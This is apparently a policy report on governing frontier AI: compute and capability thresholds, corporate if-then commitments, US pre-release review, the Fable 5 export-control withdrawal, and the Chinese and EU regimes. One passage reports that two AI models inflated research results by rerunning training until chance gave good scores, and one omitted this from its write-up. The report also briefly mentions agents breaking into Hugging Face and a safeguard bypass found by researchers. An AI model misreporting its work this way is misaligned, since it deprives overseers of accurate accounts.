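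The government can also influence suppliers by setting conditions on what publicly funded researchers buy. In 2024 the White House told agencies to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Even suppliers that had never received a grant would have had to screen orders to sell to these researchers. Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, days after the requirement was due to take effect, so there was little time to see whether it worked. A similar rule for AI could require publicly funded researchers to buy access only from developers that allow independent safety testing. Universities are a small market for those developers, so the pressure would be modest unless hospitals, schools and government departments followed the same rule.

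Some companies followed NIH's guidelines voluntarily, which suggests another way for grant conditions to spread. A public funder can pay people to work out a good safety practice, test it on its own grantees and publish it, and a legislature can later make it compulsory for everyone. Cambridge made NIH's guidelines compulsory through a local ordinance within a year. Legislation matters much more for frontier AI than it did for biology, because the most dangerous work already takes place in companies that don't need a grant.

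## Rules that apply once a threshold is crossed

Legislators who want to regulate frontier developers have to write rules for models that don't exist yet, and they disagree about whether dangerous models ever will exist. An if-then rule avoids part of that disagreement by stating in advance what must happen if AI crosses a specified threshold.

Suppose one senator sees a 5% chance that AI will be able to run its own research by 2028, and another sees a 60% chance. They are unlikely to agree on a law that slows research now. But they might agree that a company whose AI reaches that point must let inspectors in, because the first senator doubts the rule will apply any time soon and the second expects to need it. The rule doesn't help if they also disagree about whether such an AI would be dangerous.

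### The parts of a rule

American banking law has used a rule of this kind since 1991. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, which made the losses larger. Congress then took away much of the regulators' discretion. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take control of it.

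A complete rule needs an indicator, a threshold, someone to measure the indicator, a required action, an enforcer and a review date. The table compares the banking rule with two AI laws.

| Part | US banking rule | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Tangible equity as a share of assets | Training compute | Training compute |
| Threshold | 2% or less | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
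| Measurer | The bank, checked by examiners | The developer | The developer |
| Required action | Receivership or conservatorship | Test the model, reduce its risks and secure it | Publish a report on the model; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| Enforcer | Federal bank regulators | European Commission | State attorney general |
| Review | No fixed date | Whole Act every four years from 2029; the Commission can change the threshold sooner | Yearly recommendations from January 2027 |

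*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes tests under such rules as tripwires rather than forecasts. Officials don't have to predict when a model will cross the threshold, but they have to decide beforehand who will act, and with what authority and staff.

### Compute thresholds

Developers can estimate the compute used to train a language model with the formula

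C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

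A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, would be above the EU's threshold and below California's. Its developer would have the heaviest duties under the EU's rules, but the model would not be a frontier model under California's rules.

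Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using the full parameter count would wrongly give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. DeepSeek built R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, from V3.

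A compute threshold is useful mainly because a developer can calculate whether it will cross it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The figure also takes little work to calculate and is fairly hard to dispute. The EU only presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risks. The developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risks.

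### Why compute thresholds age

Better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this amount had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the compute needed today is C₀ and it halves every h months, then after t months the same ability needs

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months ago. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves every eight months, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP then, ten times the EU threshold, would need about 9 × 10^24 now, just below the threshold. If it halves every 14 months, the model would need 2.5 × 10^25 and still be above the threshold.

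The EU threshold has also become too strict because companies keep spending more on training. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, many of them no longer near the frontier.

Distillation weakens the threshold further. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU counts the compute a developer uses to generate training data, but a company that copies a rival's model through its public interface may not know how much compute produced the answers. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

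Developers also use computing power after the initial training. They may use it for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, or to let the finished model work for longer on each problem. SB 53 counts the first use but not the second. AISI's cyber tests showed that giving a model more computing power for each task can greatly extend what it can do without new training. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes from such gains that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

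Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. That is a good reason not to use compute as the only test, but compute is still useful for deciding which models officials should examine first.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, which is closer to what legislators care about. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and each company defined its own level.

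Companies' thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's April 2025 framework reserves its top level of AI self-improvement, "Critical", for a model that can do research better than the best people or that lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. If both companies tripled their pace, only Anthropic would have to declare that it had crossed its threshold. According to *2027*, by therandomarchivist, OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, one level below Critical.

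Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed a company's threshold. They also warn that arguments over where a threshold lies can block collective action, as they have in climate negotiations. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, and the US government has classified the threshold it uses under Executive Order 14409.

### Anthropic's statement of November 2026

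On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement on the company's website.

Anthropic's policy allows two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a single model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, is close to that. The second is a doubling of the pace of improvement, so that one year brings what would have been two years of progress at the earlier rate. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling researchers' speed does not automatically meet this test, because progress also depends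 on things like computing power.

Anthropic can count either an observed or an expected doubling. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. Both can be true because the assessment covered only that model, while the decision concerned the direction of the company's research.

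It makes sense for a threshold to count expected acceleration, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that caused it has finished. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously recognised an acceleration only in hindsight. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and according to Zinner, the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

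People with good access still disagreed about the date. METR thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who in November read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it.

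Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or by models. It also calls for ambitious security research, systematic checks of models' alignment and regular risk reports with outside review. It doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic had already finished one item, an automated method of finding holes in its safeguards that had to match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It did so on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

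This rule has a clear indicator and a numerical threshold, but Anthropic set the threshold, measured its own progress and decided when it had reached it. California can punish a developer that ignores its published safety framework, but thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53. The state may therefore be unable to enforce the policy that contains the threshold.

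### The July 2026 letter

AI companies' own staff made the best-known request for a way to slow AI under certain conditions. They published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

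They argued that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them. Society might need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

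OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The signatories disagreed about what they wanted, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the US government.

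Sawyer's reasoning is the strongest argument for the letter, because one can accept it without believing that AI research is about to accelerate out of control. But the letter does not define when pacing would begin, and an official who wanted to carry out the request would have to write nearly all of the rule.

### How close AI research is to automation

The Institute for Progress examined the letter's claims and found empirical support for rapid movement towards full automation, but much less evidence on how much it would accelerate AI or how dangerous that would be. In one Anthropic experiment, its models and two human researchers spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%. A simple forecasting model from METR suggests that AI will do more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. According to The Decoder, Anthropic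 has estimated that people make less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of the work it gives to Claude.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI examined whether a model could make a new discovery about AI from start to finish. The researchers chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on that technique, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing method, and the researchers compared the gains with those in the human paper.

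On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human gain. But the figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for its method making training much slower and excluded improvements outside the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and both wrote in their records that this would inflate the results. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A company that used such models as researchers would have to check everything they reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

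Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still did not match it, so the difficulty lay partly in carrying out the idea, not just in having it. But the study covers only one invention, so it can't establish that AI would fail at others. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that AI writes most new code at several frontier companies, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. A rule triggered by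 full automation would therefore not apply yet, but one triggered by the pace of progress might. Legislators have to decide whether they are worried about full automation or the pace of progress.

AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, gives a reason to monitor how fast AI advances. Faster progress could leave too little time to measure what new models can do and develop safeguards, even if people remain involved throughout.

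### Two ways to make pacing conditional

The Institute for Progress considers "pacing" too vague to be a policy and proposes an if-then version. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer, or helping society withstand AI's effects.

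AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today, which makes the plan easier to support for people who want AI's benefits. The institute also argues that a government with no plan is more likely to react crudely to a frightening incident, for example by banning new data centres. The institute would limit any policy to activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and would avoid rules that put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

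The institute does not think the evidence yet justifies redirecting anyone's resources. For now, it wants CAISI to write guidelines that include thresholds, required levels of human oversight and a suitable division of resources between capability and safety research. Even then, crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider action. That leaves the government a great deal of the kind of discretion that Congress took away from bank regulators in 1991. This is a reasonable starting point while nobody knows where to set the thresholds, but officials would still have to make the most contentious decision during a crisis.

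In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that if a new model is much more capable than its predecessors, its developer should have to wait before using it to help build the next frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the first wait would last 60 to 90 days and that a qualified agency could extend it. Safety work would be exempt. Amodei would also let an agency such as CAISI set capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety. He prefers these thresholds to limits on computing power but does not suggest where to set the thresholds.

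According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is an eighth of METR's latest doubling time for the time horizon, while the legal wait would last between half and four-fifths of that doubling time. The 14-day wait gives staff time for some extra tests, but hardly enough for an outside body to repeat them.

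Others oppose letting companies cross a threshold by meeting conditions. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports safety experts' view that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. A ban avoids arguments about whether a company's safeguards are good enough, but like a threshold, it requires a way to measure whether AI is too powerful, preferably before someone builds it.

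### Keeping a rule up to date

A computing threshold in US export rules has already gone out of date. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to military buyers in countries such as China. In 1999 a new Apple desktop computer exceeded that limit. The government had announced a higher one, but Congress required six months' notice before any change took effect. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million.

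Legislators can keep a compute threshold up to date by letting officials change it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as training methods and hardware improve. The European Parliament and the member states each have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. This is much faster than passing a new law, though companies will lobby the Commission over the number. In the United States, Congress would have to delegate this power in clear terms, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

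From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can make the change. Xavier recommends that public bodies review their own controls every three or six months and examine incidents and near misses each time. Scheduled reviews alone can still miss a sudden jump in ability, so it makes sense to also start a review when an agreed warning sign appears, as Mengesha and colleagues favour.

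A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. It can reassure people who fear that emergency powers will become permanent, but the record is mixed. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The federal ban on assault weapons, by contrast, lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Deadlock could also cause an AI safety rule to lapse just as models became more dangerous. Legislators could reduce that risk by applying the expiry date only to the threshold, so that the duty it triggers stays in force. For example, a lower default threshold could take effect if the agency had not confirmed or revised the existing one within a year.

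### Thresholds that companies can move

A company that sets its own threshold can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

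Some changes to a company's safety goals are justified, since the company may learn that it chose a poor indicator. Anthropic keeps a public archive of the safety goals it has completed or changed, so outsiders can at least see what happened. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions why companies should police themselves at all, and notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it.

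A threshold written into law is harder to change because officials have to change it in public. But a company can still follow the wording of the rule while ignoring its purpose. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined developer to game.

### Disputed measurements

METR's plausible range for Anthropic's acceleration ran from well below a doubling to well above it. On this evidence, a rule that applied whenever a doubling was plausible would have taken effect, but one that required a clear doubling would not. Legislators can state in advance how certain the measurer must be that a company has crossed the threshold.

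The EU's presumption is a good example to follow. A developer whose model crosses an easily measured threshold could face a modest duty, such as admitting inspectors, unless it could show that the model was safe. The developer holds most of the evidence, so missing evidence should count against it. The government should need stronger proof before taking an expensive action, such as halting a training run.

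### Action that comes too late

The Government Accountability Office reviewed the banking rule in 2011 and found that it had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund in the financial crisis. Capital tends to fall after a bank is already in trouble, so although regulators acted when the rule required, they were too late to avoid the losses.

A rule-maker can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level. If the indicator doubles every d months and preparation takes L months, then

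threshold = dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

Suppose officials decide that a time horizon of 1,000 hours would be dangerous and that they need a year to prepare. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, they should act at about 300 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR more recently found, they should act at about 100 hours, which public models would reach in roughly seven months if the trend continued. A low threshold will cause more false alarms, so the first action should be modest. Hiring inspectors at 100 hours would be easier to defend than stopping research.

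### Rivals abroad

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but each loses ground if it slows down alone. A domestic law can solve this among American companies by binding them all at once. But Chinese developers could continue without slowing down, and the Institute for Progress accepts that enforcement only at home might put American companies at a disadvantage.

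The size of that disadvantage depends on the action. Better security and monitoring put a company at relatively little disadvantage, and make its models harder for a rival to steal. A 90-day wait sets it back more, but is shorter than the lag AISI found in cyber ability between closed frontier models and the best open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. One wait would probably leave the American companies ahead, but repeated waits might not. The EU avoids part of the problem by applying its rules to anyone who sells in its market, including American and Chinese developers, but it has little control over models that a company uses only internally.

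A government could make costly restrictions depend on what rivals do. For example, it could stop a type of training only while inspectors can confirm that China has stopped it too. The July letter asked for an international effort for this reason. Until the tools for such checks exist, domestic rules will be easiest to defend when they require actions that are worth taking even if no one else takes them.

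## Government review before a model is released

Officials can use a threshold to identify models that deserve attention, but they may also want to examine a model before its release and perhaps stop that release. Between June and December 2026, the United States gained a way to do both without passing a law. The White House first set up a voluntary scheme, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

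### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. PBS reported that Trump called off a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that the White House won over a sceptical industry by cutting the review period from 90 days to 30.

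Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

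The test covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The timing is also looser than many press accounts suggested. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves. Just Security points out that a model might never be released to the public.

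### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

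After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

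The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that the government had given it no written evidence of anything worse.

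Anthropic later tested eight other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight could produce the exploit demonstration. These were the company's own tests, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders had made much the same point in an open letter. AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. If one narrow bypass were reason enough to withdraw a model, no frontier model could stay on sale. The government's stronger argument is that Anthropic refused a request to act, but outsiders can't check what officials asked for or how the company answered.

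Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic also made commitments beyond the filter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, co-ordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large allocation of computing power. On 2 June, officials had invited companies to offer this kind of co-operation. Anthropic had promised it by the end of the month, while its main product was under a government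 ban.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The June letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

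Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds Commerce's legal basis weak. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreign nationals of every country. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Neither establishes that a person who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export.

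American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But users of Fable 5 never see its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, as Anthropic has often warned. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this argument. The rules exclude finished programs from this kind of export, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them.

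Rozenshtein is more willing to call the case plausible, because the rules define technology broadly enough to cover some dangerous answers a model might give. That definition would support a ban on those answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

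The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case may end without a ruling, and the department could impose them again.

### GPT-5.6

In late June, officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to the government for about a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and allow only about 20 at first. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government.

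No official publicly cited a law for this request or explained what the model had to do to pass. The classified test was not due until August. OpenAI's results gave some grounds for caution but did not suggest an emergency. The company's best version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found bugs in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*). OpenAI complied with the request but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems.

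The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, less than two weeks after the preview began. The preview was a much more proportionate safety measure than the action against Anthropic, because a small group of customers could use the model while testing continued and nobody lost a service they already relied on.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The order classifies the cyber test and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told reporters that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

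Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended White House briefings on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Various officials take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge. The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

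The framework excludes open models. It depends on developers' co-operation, so it could have done little about Chinese open models, as a lobbyist told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But it also excludes American ones. On safety grounds alone, a check before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall their weights after publication.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some smaller companies that make open models worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. These companies also aren't sure whether they could submit a model for review.

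### The White House Accord

On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. On 3 December Reuters reported the first firm dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies must have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

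The accord covers more of a company's work than the August framework does, because an auditor can examine how the company operates between releases. But the accord is weaker in that a company can miss a deadline without breaking the law.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

| Step | Legal basis | Who decides | Criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Presidential authority; no AI statute cited | NSA director designates models; developers choose whether to take part | Classified test of cyber ability | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
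| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export control law | Commerce Department | None published | To the same department; limited review in court |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, 26 June | None cited; a request | Administration officials and OpenAI | None published | None, though OpenAI could in theory have refused |
| Framework, August | Executive Order 14409 | Various officials | Closed, state-of-the-art, a national security risk | None made public |
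| White House Accord, 29 September | None; voluntary commitments | Companies and their auditors, with officials setting deadlines | Standards due 31 January 2027 | None made public |

The administration says the scheme is voluntary. Under the June order, nothing in the section on frontier models may be read as authorising mandatory licensing or approval before release. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them.

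Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disagrees. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that together they do, because companies know what happened to Anthropic and so treat a request as an order. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, he added that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, who can read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question directly affects Britain's AISI, which depends on receiving models early.

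Commentators on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary" approval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result looked likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything Biden had done.

The order's promise not to create licensing limits only what officials may do under that one section, so Commerce could use export law ten days later without breaching it. A company couldn't sue over a breach, because the order gives nobody enforceable rights.

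As Conner says, the government can now stop a leading American company from releasing a closed model, but "licensing" makes the process sound more orderly than it is. Licence applicants can normally read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. AI developers have none of these protections. The government also has no legal duty to review any model, so a dangerous one could reach the public if its developer didn't volunteer it for review. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November, and outsiders can't tell what part officials played in either launch.

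### China's filing system

China has required a check before public release since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The requirement applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

The company first tests its own model against a national standard, or pays someone else to do it. It must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a legitimate set. The company sends the results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can test the model itself before passing the file to the national office. Officials publish lists of the services that have passed, which numbered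 346 by the end of March 2025.

China's system has clearer numerical criteria than the American one, and its limit on refusals discourages companies from passing the test with a model that won't answer anything. But it mostly covers the content a model produces, so a model could pass while being very good at cyberattacks. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

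China may soon widen its approach. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. These standards could apply during training and internal use, which the filing system does not cover, but the agency has not yet shown how they would work.

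The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that American review could become like the Chinese system. An administration that can block a company's release, and the revenue from it, can ask for reasonable safety measures one year and for control over what a model says the next.

### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The EU does not require approval before release. Developers must meet their duties when they put a model on the market, and the Commission can intervene if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a risk at EU level.

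Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer about a problem with its model, and the developer can offer to fix it. If the offer is good enough, the Commission can make it binding and close the matter. Otherwise it can order the developer to take measures, including recalling the model, and fine it if it doesn't comply. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

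If Commerce had followed a procedure like this in June, Anthropic would probably have offered its new filter during the dialogue, and Fable 5 might never have gone offline. The procedure's weakness is timing, because a dialogue takes weeks and the Commission normally acts after a model is already on sale. This delay is tolerable if the model runs on its developer's computers, but it makes the procedure useless if the model's weights are already public.

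The United States lacks such intermediate steps. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials need remedies proportionate to the problem. Two such remedies, a better filter and a limited launch, emerged by accident over the summer. A law could list these alongside closer monitoring of users, and let officials order a full withdrawal only when they can explain why nothing milder would work.

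Officials would also need a way to rank problems. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for scoring methods of bypassing safeguards. It scores each method on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability because weaker models could do the same thing. The scale needs outside checking because it is being written by the companies it would be used to judge, but it is better than having no scale, as was the case in June.

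### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to licensing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill leaves much of what should happen after a bad result to a later plan.

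The FRONTIER Act, best known for its reporting duties, would put federal oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants that oversight in an agency the public can see and question, not inside the national security apparatus (Nolan). Conner wants rules that would let a president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He considers the FRONTIER Act and a separate AI Kill Switch Act early attempts at such rules.

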